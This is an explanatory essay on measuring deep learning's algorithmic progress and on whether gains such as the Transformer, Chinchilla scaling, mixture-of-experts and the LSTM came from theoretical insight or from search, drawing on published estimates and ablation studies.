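# How much of deep learning's algorithmic progress came from understanding, and how much from trial and error

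## How algorithmic progress is measured and how its origins can be classified

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses examples to train neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. It became the field's main method after 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Performance has risen since then because developers have used far more computation to train each network and researchers have found ways to reach the same performance with less. The fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance is usually called algorithmic progress.

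Some of the ideas behind deep learning's algorithmic progress came from understanding, when researchers used a mathematical argument or a close study of a network's failures to find a better design. Others came from trying many variants and keeping the best one. Nobody has measured the split directly. Estimating it requires a unit for the size of each gain and a rule for classifying where the gain came from, and the estimate depends on which unit and rule are chosen.

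### What training a network involves

A neural network is a chain of layers, and the arrangement of those layers is called its architecture. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a probability for each possible label. A language model takes in text, split into word fragments called tokens, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next.

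The weights start at random values, so the first predictions are useless. Training improves them in a loop. The training program runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, which is the model's average prediction error. For a language model, the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule of calculus from the last layer back to the first to compute the gradient, which measures, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the loop starts again with new examples. The rule for turning gradients into steps is called the optimizer.

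The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model. A common approximation for language models is six FLOPs per weight per token, so training a model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Developers today first pretrain a model on a large body of text, then turn it into a useful assistant through post-training. Most measurements of algorithmic progress concern pretraining, because developers publish little about the compute they use for post-training.

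Loss falls in a regular way as networks and datasets grow, and researchers describe the regularity with scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict loss from compute, model size or amount of data. A standard one is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, and E the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes. The other letters stand for constants that researchers fit to data. The exponents set the pace of improvement. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, which means that ten times as much data cuts the last term to about 43% of its former size.

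### Compute-equivalent gain, effective compute and log shares

A scaling law describes one particular recipe. A better recipe reaches the same loss with less compute, and the compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed. If an older recipe needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach some target loss and a new optimizer reduces that to 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the gain is 2×. A developer who adopts the optimizer and still uses 10²¹ FLOP gets a model as good as the old recipe would have produced with 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. That larger number is the effective compute, which is the actual training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain.

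The factor only has meaning relative to a reference algorithm, the older method used for comparison. It can also depend on scale. Some innovations help by about the same factor at every amount of compute, while others help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones, so they have no single compute-equivalent gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token, might be 1.1× more efficient than an ordinary model at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4× more efficient at 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that where such innovations matter, progress can look unbounded against one reference algorithm and absent against another.

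Gains from separate innovations multiply, assuming that the innovations don't interfere with each other. For example, one that cuts compute tenfold and one that halves it together cut it twentyfold. However, the share of the savings credited to each depends on which is counted first. If a training run needs 100 units of compute and the tenfold gain is counted first, it saves 90 units and the halving saves another 5, so the tenfold gain gets 95% of the credit. If the halving is counted first, it saves 50 units and the tenfold gain saves 45, which is 47% of the total.

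Logarithms remove the dependence on order because they turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 10 is 77% of the logarithm of 20, and the logarithm of 2 is the other 23%. These percentages are the two innovations' log shares. The two best-known measurements in the field are total gains of 44× and 22,000×. A 2× gain has a log share of about 18% in the first and about 7% in the second.

### How large the gains have been

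The 44× figure comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI. They trained architectures newer than AlexNet and counted the FLOPs each needed to match the accuracy AlexNet had reached in 2012 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 the count had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. The method measures the gain directly, without a statistical model, but its target is fixed and fairly low, so it misses innovations that help only at higher accuracy.

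Language offers no equally convenient target, because developers have rarely trained their models to a common loss on a common text. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, therefore worked from published results. They collected 231 models and fitted a scaling law with two extra terms:

L = E + A/(q·N)^α + B/(r·D)^β

Here q stands for how efficiently a model uses its weights and r for how efficiently it uses its data. If q doubles, a network performs like an older one with twice as many weights. In the fit, both factors grow exponentially with the calendar year, and their growth rates give the pace of algorithmic progress. The estimated halving time of the compute requirement is about 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, according to the authors' summary for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

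The widely quoted total of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023 also comes from their work. Such totals are sensitive to the estimated rate, because small differences compound. Over eleven years, a halving time of 14 months gives a total of about 700×, and one of 5 months gives nearly 90 million. The 22,000× figure corresponds to a halving time of roughly nine months, which is well inside the interval, but the interval is also consistent with many other totals.

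Whitfill raises a more basic objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). The fitted formula includes the calendar year but not who trained the model, so it assumes that all labs have equally good algorithms at any given time. But some labs have better algorithms than others, and labs decide how much to spend on a training run after seeing how well their algorithms work. If the labs with the best algorithms also gather the most data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If those labs instead use less data because they are already ahead of their rivals, the fit overestimates it. Both are plausible, and Whitfill does not claim to know which is right.

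A gap between two estimates of the exponent β suggests that this bias may have inflated the estimated rate of progress. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, where the bias cannot arise, but only about 0.04 in the fit to published models. The estimated rate has β in its denominator, so as a first approximation it would be about nine times too high. This correction applies to the exponential growth rate, so if it applied to the whole of a 3× yearly gain, it would leave about 1.13×. Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. In Whitfill's simulations, the bias can go in either direction. With a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between algorithm quality and dataset size produces an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produces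 93%, though the exact figures depend on how much the simulated labs differ. Experiments would avoid the problem because the experimenter chooses the compute.

Later estimates have mostly replaced loss with benchmark scores, which also pick up some of the gains from post-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model. They then assumed that capability C depends on training compute F as

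C = k·log F + b

where k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithm. To find k they needed models that differ in compute and in nothing else, and they had enough data for just three families, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, and exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, so the compute requirement fell about 6× a year. Almost everything hangs on k. With the value from the LLaMA 2 family the answer is 4×, and with the value from LLaMA 3.1 it is 20×. The formula also gives every innovation the same effect at every scale, an assumption the data were too thin to test.

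A simpler approach is to pick a level of capability, find each model that reached it with less compute than any before, and draw a line through them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) did this for models from 2023 to 2025. The median line gave 16× a year, and an average with subjective weights gave 60×. A commenter on the post's LessWrong version replied that the result was due to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Both have a reputation for making up for inefficient algorithms with more compute, so any later model looks very efficient by comparison. This criticism seems fair if the 60× is taken as a measure of progress by the best developers. It matters less for how quickly others catch up, which is what the title refers to.

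| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most capable models | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most efficient models | Mostly pretraining | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| MIRI, expectation for the following year | Pretraining and post-training | 20× | 2× to 200× |
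| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The last row comes from a newsletter essay that surveys the literature. The essay is also the source of the wide range in the first row, which reflects a recalculation with updated data. Across all the pretraining estimates, Epoch AI found error bars from about 1.1× to 300× a year. The essay's author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks a gain of several times a year is likely, partly because of a comparison that needs little statistics. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year. The author also suspects that much of the measured gain comes from better training data, so "algorithmic" progress may be partly a misnomer.

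Companies with access to their own records have recently made stronger statements. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth of model capabilities. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on the same day that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If outsiders also overestimate the compute used to train other recent models, that error has biased their estimates of algorithmic progress downward.

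This can be checked against the published rates. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grows 4.1× a year. If algorithms add a compute-equivalent gain of 3× a year, they account for 44% of the growth in effective compute, measured in log shares. At the newer, higher rates, they account for more than half: 56% for a gain of 6× a year and 62% for 10×. For the years up to 2023, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues credited 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models to more compute and data. The two positions can both be right, because they cover different years and Kaplan's view is of one company in particular.

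The newest public data come from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This does not settle the matter, because more compute lowers loss just as better algorithms do, and converting the curve into a compute-equivalent gain would require knowing the training compute behind each model.

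However these disputes are resolved, the headline estimates don't show where the gains came from. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues model efficiency as growing with time, so a theorem and a lucky guess that brought equal gains would affect the estimate in the same way. They acknowledge in their summary for Epoch AI that the model cannot reliably estimate the effect of specific innovations, and in the full paper that it cannot separate better data from better use of the same data. Finding the origins of the gains requires measuring each innovation separately and looking up its history.

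### Sorting innovations by origin

The same improvement can arise in very different ways. One example is a better scale for the random values that a network's weights have before training. The signal fades as it passes through the layers if these values are too small and explodes if they are too large. Either way the network trains badly, so a better starting scale saves a meaningful amount of compute.

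Researchers could find a good starting scale for a network's weights in four ways. With theory, they work out on paper how the size of the signal changes from layer to layer and derive the scale that keeps it steady. With inspection of network behavior, they record the size of each layer's output in a network that fails to train, see the signal die out by the twentieth layer, and raise the scale. With guided trial, they suspect only that the starting scale matters, so they try eight values and keep the best. With automated search, a program varies the scale together with forty other settings and keeps whatever scores highest, without anyone asking why. A person who changes things at random and keeps what works is doing the same by hand. All four methods could produce the same number in the same line of code, and the same compute-equivalent gain.

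An innovation is insight-driven if theory or inspection suggested it before anyone tried it. It is search-driven if someone found it by trying variants and keeping the one that scored best, with no prior explanation of why it should work. In guided trial, which falls between the two, the researcher follows a hunch about where to look and then picks the variant that scores best. How much credit the hunch deserves is a matter of judgment.

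Unlike the example, most real innovations have more than one origin. A derivation may give the form of a rule but leave a constant that researchers have to find by trial and error. Or one group may observe a failure, a second may explain it, and a third may find the fix while working on something else. Anyone classifying such a case has to decide whose contribution counts, and splitting the credit makes that decision visible, while a single label hides it.

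Explanations also often come after the result. Scientific papers present the argument before the experiments, whatever order the work took place in, so a reader cannot easily tell a motive from a later rationalization. Batch normalization, which rescales the numbers passing between layers during training, is an awkward case. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015 and attributed its benefits to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", the drift in a layer's inputs as earlier layers change. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT deliberately reintroduced such drift by adding noise, and networks with batch normalization still trained about as well. The stated theory was therefore probably wrong about why the method works, but it may still have led to the method. The definition of insight-driven depends on what came first, so a mistaken theory qualifies if it did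 lead to the method. This standard favors theory, and some readers will think it gives theory too much credit.

Every idea also has to pass an experiment before researchers adopt it, however elegant its derivation. The essay from Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. Benchmark results in a paper therefore don't show that the idea came from trial and error. The number of earlier attempts would be more informative. If theory suggested a hundred changes and tests rejected ninety-nine, it is unclear whether the remaining one owes more to the theory or to the tests, and researchers seldom publish the ninety-nine. The best evidence is what the inventors recorded before they knew the answer, such as an earlier analysis of the problem, a log of failed runs, or a dated record of each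 change and the reason for it.

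## Which innovations account for the measured gains in language models

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to break the 22,000× estimate for language models into the contributions of individual innovations. They trained small models with older and newer components and measured how much compute each change saved. Most of the changes saved little, and the bulk of the gain the researchers could account for came from a new architecture and a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger network and more data. Both innovations save more compute as training runs grow.

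The new architecture is the Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. The older architecture in the comparison is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory from one token to the next. A Transformer uses an operation called attention to draw directly on every earlier token when it predicts the next one. During training, it can also process all the tokens of a passage at once, which suits modern chips.

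### Small changes, tested one at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes or reverts one component to see what it contributed. Gundlach and colleagues started from a Transformer with 3.6 million weights and modern components, trained it on 20 tokens of web text per weight, and then replaced one component at a time, usually with an older alternative. For each version they tried several learning rates, which set the size of the optimizer's steps. They compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

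| Component | Older choice | Newer choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of normalization, which rescales the numbers passing through the network | After each block | Before each block | 1.87× |
| Optimizer | SGD, plain gradient descent on batches | AdamW, which adapts the step for each weight | 1.67× |
| Position encoding, which marks the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44× |
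| Activation function, the nonlinear function in a layer | GELU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Normalization formula | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Schedule for changing the learning rate during training | Inverse square root | Cosine | Under 1.05× |

These gains do not multiply as the usual accounting assumes. To test the combination, the group built a "Retro" Transformer with the older activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer would be 3.55× more efficient than the Retro version, but the measured gain was 1.33×. From an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7, so almost all of the shortfall comes from the four components changed in the Retro Transformer.

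Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by suggesting that an old component may do more harm in a modern network than it did in the network it was designed for. They compare it to a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it. Judging a modern engine by that comparison would overrate it. The exact size of the effect is uncertain. When the group compared individual training curves instead of fitted lines, the estimate for the four components was 2.7×, much closer to the prediction. Even so, the result is a reason not to multiply the gains that separate papers report, since doing so would exaggerate what a long series of small changes achieved.

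### An advantage that grows with compute

In the second set of experiments, the researchers trained each type of model at a range of sizes. The modern and Retro Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million weights, and the LSTMs, which followed a 2017 recipe, had between 1.6 and 20.5 million. Every model trained on 40 tokens per weight. To set the learning rates fairly, the researchers tried eight values at each of eleven sizes in short runs and fitted a curve for the best value at every size. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which is very little compute by industry standards.

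From each family they kept the points with the lowest loss for their compute and fitted a scaling law:

L = 1.9 + A·C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, 1.9 is the estimated loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants for each family. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the four newer components reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at every scale tested. The choice between SGD and AdamW also had little effect on the exponent. The LSTM has a lower exponent, so it falls further behind as compute increases. It needed 7.9× as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29× as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating the fits to the compute of notable models in 2017 gives a gain of about 77×, close to the 60× that *Algorithmic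 progress in language models* attributes to the same change.

The gain grows with compute because the exponents differ. To match the loss of a Transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two amounts, so it grows as C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

### The total at 2023 compute

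A developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade network size against the amount of training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any budget increase into size. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and data should grow in about equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. Kaplan's group had misjudged the ratio partly because its experiments were small.

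Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value of this correction without training any models. They assumed Hoffmann's formula for the loss was correct, used it to find the loss for the network size and amount of data that Kaplan's rule prescribes at a given budget, and calculated how much less compute is needed to reach the same loss under the Chinchilla rule. The gain is almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1.8× at 10²¹ and about 7× at 10²³. The calculation assumes that developers followed the first rule and then the second, but they acknowledge that the recipe for many models is unknown.

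Putting the pieces together and extending them to the compute of notable models in 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360× over an LSTM. The log shares follow directly from the three factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Natural logarithm | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early Transformer with Kaplan's data ratio | 352× | 5.86 | 72% |
| Kaplan's data ratio to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 1.31 | 16% |
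| Everything else | 2.6× | 0.96 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 8.12 | 100% |

The last factor is close to the product of the measured 1.33× for the four newer components and an assumed 2× for mixture-of-experts models. The 1.33× alone has a log share of only about 4%.

If these shares are even roughly right, the split between understanding and trial and error depends mainly on how Google's researchers arrived at the Transformer, and to a lesser degree on how Hoffmann's group found a better ratio of training data to model size. The many small improvements to the Transformer since 2017 would hardly change the split, even if they all came from theory or all from trial and error.

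### How a single change can look like yearly progress

Suppose that a lab switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2017, when the switch is worth 77×, and makes no further algorithmic improvements. It only raises its training compute by 4.1× a year, the historical trend for notable models. A gain that grows as C^0.39, where C is training compute, then rises by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Gundlach and colleagues put the factor slightly lower, at about 1.63. At that rate, the lab's gain over LSTMs is 126× in 2018, 205× in 2019 and about 1,440× in 2023.

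These gains double every 17 months, forming a straight line on a logarithmic chart. An analyst who fitted efficiency against the calendar year would conclude that the lab was making steady algorithmic progress, although its researchers have had no new ideas since 2017. Compute has also grown steadily in the real world, so it is hard to distinguish statistically between a stream of innovations and a single innovation whose value rises with scale.

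The measured rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm. Suppose the lab's Transformers all use a mixture of experts that makes them a constant 2× more efficient than dense Transformers, which use all their weights for every token. The lab's models improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but show no progress compared with dense Transformers because the 2× advantage doesn't grow.

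Which innovations get credit for a gain also depends on the reference. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project can train, for about $73, a model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that this 600× saving might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from engineering optimizations. This breakdown is a guess by an author with no experience of training language models. But however the saving is divided, none of it comes from the invention of the Transformer, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer.

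By one estimate, about half of the total gain, measured in logarithms, depends on large training runs. The first version of the MIT study estimated a total gain of 21,400× at the 2025 compute frontier. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that the same innovations would have brought 155× if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, enough to train a network of about 90 million weights on 20 tokens per weight. A gain of 155× corresponds to a doubling time of 13 months, compared with 7 months along the historical path of rising compute. Almost all of the 155× comes from the switch to the Transformer.

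### How reliable the estimates are

The 3,360× total depends on extending the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude, since the largest Transformers in the scaling runs used only roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The statistical error in each exponent is at most 0.001, but that excludes errors from imperfect tuning or the choice of data. To see how much such errors could matter, Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. A harsher test, which held the constant A fixed, gave totals from 17× to 2.16 million×, but it also moved the curves away from the measured losses. In all the tests, the Transformer and the data ratio together supplied most of the gain, so the evidence is much better for which innovations mattered most than for how large the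 total was.

The LSTM baseline is a more serious weakness, because all of the long extrapolation depends on its exponent. The group took reasonable care with it. They switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because this cut the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They also tried a two-layer version, which did worse at every size. But they tuned only the learning rate at each size and took most other settings from a recipe for networks of about 10 million weights. Backpropagation in the LSTM reached back only 32 tokens, while the Transformer trained on passages of 128. The short passages may have hurt the Transformer too, since attention is most useful on longer ones.

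Engineers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but the paper found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. It acknowledges that better settings for LSTMs could narrow the gap or even change the exponents. Better settings have narrowed a similar gap before, between SGD and Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives. Researchers long thought that SGD was inherently worse for training Transformers, until Srećković and colleagues showed in 2025 that the right settings leave only a small difference.

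Earlier studies also disagree about whether architecture can change the exponent. The paper cites Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found little change across architectures. However, Droppo and Elibol (2021) compared LSTMs and Transformers directly on speech data and also found that Transformers improve faster with scale. Their result makes the finding more credible, even if the exact difference in exponents is uncertain.

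The first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave a total gain of 6,930× at 2023 compute, about twice the current figure. The paper's abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, still gives the older number. The combined share of the Transformer and the data ratio fell only from 89% to 88% between versions.

The revision widened the gap between the total and the 22,000× gain that the group set out to explain, leaving a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, might account for 1.68× and better data for up to 3×, but the group left both out of its total because the evidence was too uncertain. If the 22,000× figure is right and other innovations fill the gap, the Transformer's log share falls from 72% to 59% and the data ratio's from 16% to 13%. The 22,000× figure is very uncertain, so its rough agreement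 with the group's total only weakly supports either number.

Some innovations don't appear in this accounting because they save time or memory without saving FLOPs. FlashAttention, for example, does the same attention calculation two to four times faster than a standard implementation by making fewer transfers to and from a chip's slow memory. Other innovations make training more stable or allow models to handle longer texts. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects that such changes should explain part of the historical gain, so a study that accounts for nearly all of it without them probably contains some compensating error. This objection was stronger against the first version, which left a gap of only about 3×.

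Companies may also have unpublished innovations, which experiments on published methods cannot measure. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that frontier AI companies regularly find compute multipliers, often of about 1.2×, sometimes of about 2× and occasionally of about 10×. But the MIT group's results on combining changes suggest that many 1.2× improvements would together yield a smaller gain than their product.

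### A similar split from published results

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues had already divided innovations by whether their benefits depend on scale, relying mainly on results from the papers that introduced the innovations. They estimated a gain of 20× to 50× for the Transformer. The lower figure comes from an English-to-French translation test in which the Transformer matched the best competing single model with about one twenty-third of the compute. The upper figure comes from comparing a larger Transformer with an ensemble, a set of models whose predictions are combined. Ensembles use much more compute for a small gain in accuracy, so that comparison probably overstates the Transformer's advantage.

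The team classified mixture-of-experts models (7× to 11×) and sparse attention (4.8× to 7×) as compute-dependent too. Sparse attention saves computation by letting each token draw on only some of the earlier ones. They classified rotary position encoding (1.7×) and layer normalization (1.67×) as compute-independent. If these gains multiply, the compute-dependent innovations account for 86% to 89% of the total on a log scale, almost the same share as in the MIT study. The match is partly a coincidence, because the MIT group treats mixture-of-experts as scale-invariant and does not count sparse attention. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), an account of the study for Epoch AI, gives a higher share of "perhaps ~99%" without showing the calculation.

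The study's own experiments give the classification little support. The researchers trained models of about 50 and 110 million weights for 50,000 steps each and compared several changes with a baseline. They lacked the resources to test mixture-of-experts models.

| Change | Classification | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Compute-independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
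| Rotary position encoding | Compute-independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | Compute-dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

A compute-independent gain should stay about the same as a model grows, but the combined gain in the third row fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The two compute-dependent changes improved with size, as predicted, but neither reached the point where it saved compute. The sparse attention result also contradicts the study's own definition. At the larger size, the model with sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline ever did (3.418 against 3.542), which should mean a gain of at least 1×. With only two sizes and this inconsistency, the experiments are weak evidence of what happens at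 larger scales.

### Mixture-of-experts gains may also grow

Each mixture-of-experts layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. The network can therefore hold many more weights without using more FLOPs per token. The MIT group did not test this design because the routing is hard to get working in small models. They took a gain of at most 2× from earlier comparisons and applied it at every scale.

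Other work suggests that the gain is larger and grows with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fitted a scaling law to mixture-of-experts models and predicted that a design with a 3.1% activation ratio would gain more than 7× over dense models at 10²² FLOP. Forethought cites another study that estimates a 20× gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP and also finds that the gain grows with compute. The two estimates are far apart, so it is uncertain how fast the gain grows, even if both are right that it does.

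One reason for the disagreement may be the amount of training data. A commenter on the LessWrong post *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai* pointed to experiments in which models that used one in eight of their experts gained 3×, but needed three times as many tokens per active weight as a dense model to get the full benefit. Models that used one in 32 gained 6× and needed six times as many. A comparison that gives mixture-of-experts models only the amount of data that suits a dense model therefore underestimates their gain. On the other side, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes theoretical conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and leaves the exponents the same, so the gain would be roughly equal at every scale.

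If mixture-of-experts contributed 7× rather than the 2× assumed in the MIT estimate, the total gain would rise from 3,360× to about 11,800×. Mixture-of-experts would then account for 21% of the gain on a log scale, ahead of the data ratio at 14%, and the Transformer's share would fall to 63%. These shares probably describe recent models better than 2023 models, because the improved methods for scaling up the number of experts fall outside the period Gundlach and colleagues studied.

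## The LSTM: an architecture derived from an analysis of gradients

The LSTM, the baseline that Gundlach and colleagues used to measure the Transformer, is much older than the gains they studied. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published it in 1997. In his 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Hochreiter had worked out why the networks of the time could not learn connections between distant parts of a sequence. The LSTM's central component follows from that analysis in a few lines of algebra.

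### Why gradients vanish or explode

The LSTM and its predecessors are recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers, called the state, from each step of a sequence to the next. In a network with a single unit, the state at step t is

s_t = f(w·s_{t−1} + u·x_t)

where x_t is the input, w and u are weights and f is a nonlinear function. The weights are the same at every step, so a recurrent network that reads 100 tokens behaves like a network of 100 identical layers.

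Suppose the network makes a bad prediction at the end of the sequence because it lost a piece of information from the beginning. To correct this, backpropagation has to carry the error signal back to the first step. By the chain rule, each step back multiplies the signal by w·f′, where f′ is the slope of f at that step. If the factor is 0.9 at every step, the signal shrinks over 100 steps to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of its original size, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. If the factor is 1.1, the signal grows about 14,000-fold, which is called the exploding gradient problem.

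*An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures* (Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015) explains that exploding gradients are easy to control by shrinking any gradient that exceeds a size limit. Vanishing gradients are harder to fix because the gradient as a whole does not become small. It is the sum of contributions from every step, and the recent ones far outweigh the distant ones. The network therefore learns short-range patterns but misses long-range ones.

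*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) outlines the analysis from the thesis. A common choice for f was the logistic function, an S-shaped curve whose slope never exceeds 0.25, so the factor w·f′ is below 1 whenever w is smaller than 4 in absolute value. Larger starting weights generally don't help, because they push the unit toward the flat ends of the curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it scales the recent and distant contributions equally.

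Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, reached the same problem by asking what a network needs to store one bit of information for a long time while irrelevant inputs keep arriving. One solution is an attractor, a state toward which nearby states move, so that small disturbances die out. But a gradient measures the effect of a small disturbance, so a network that damps disturbances also damps its gradients. They proved that while a network stores a bit this way, the gradient with respect to the distant past goes to zero.

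Their main remedies were new ways of training the same kind of network. One was simulated annealing, which tries random changes to the weights and sometimes accepts a change that increases the error. It did well on all three of their test problems but took about ten times as much training as the other methods. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber started from a very similar analysis of the problem but changed the network instead, so the analysis alone did not determine the solution.

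### A cell that keeps the error constant

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber asked what would keep the error signal constant in a unit connected to itself. The condition is

w·f′ = 1

for every input the unit might receive. Only a straight line has the same slope everywhere, so f must be linear with slope 1/w. The simplest choice is w = 1 and f(x) = x. Without new input, such a unit copies its state unchanged from one step to the next, and an error signal passes back through it at full strength over ten steps or a thousand.

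This unit alone works only on simple problems, because it has to exchange information with the rest of the network. Suppose it must hold the first word of a sentence until the end. The weight on its input has to be large to let the first word in but small to keep later words out, so training pushes it both up and down. The weight on its output has a similar conflict, because it has to be large at the end, when the network needs the stored value, and small before then.

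Hochreiter and Schmidhuber resolved these conflicts with gates, which are units whose output lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies another signal. The resulting memory cell computes

c_t = c_{t−1} + i_t·g(a_t)

y_t = o_t·h(c_t)

where c_t is the cell's content, a_t its weighted input, y_t its output, and g and h are functions that keep values within a fixed range. The input gate i_t controls what enters the cell, and the output gate o_t controls what leaves it. The network computes both gates at every step from its current input and previous outputs, and training adjusts the weights involved.

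The gates also protect the cell from noise, as an attractor would have. A self-connection of 1 does not damp disturbances, but a closed input gate keeps them out of the cell.

Some of the design was less principled. The algebra determines the cell, but the argument for gates allows other solutions. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also started some gates partly closed, to stop the contents of cells from drifting and the network from using cells as constants early in training. They cut off the gradient wherever it left a cell, and found in a few experiments that the full gradient did no better. They chose their network sizes "quite arbitrarily".

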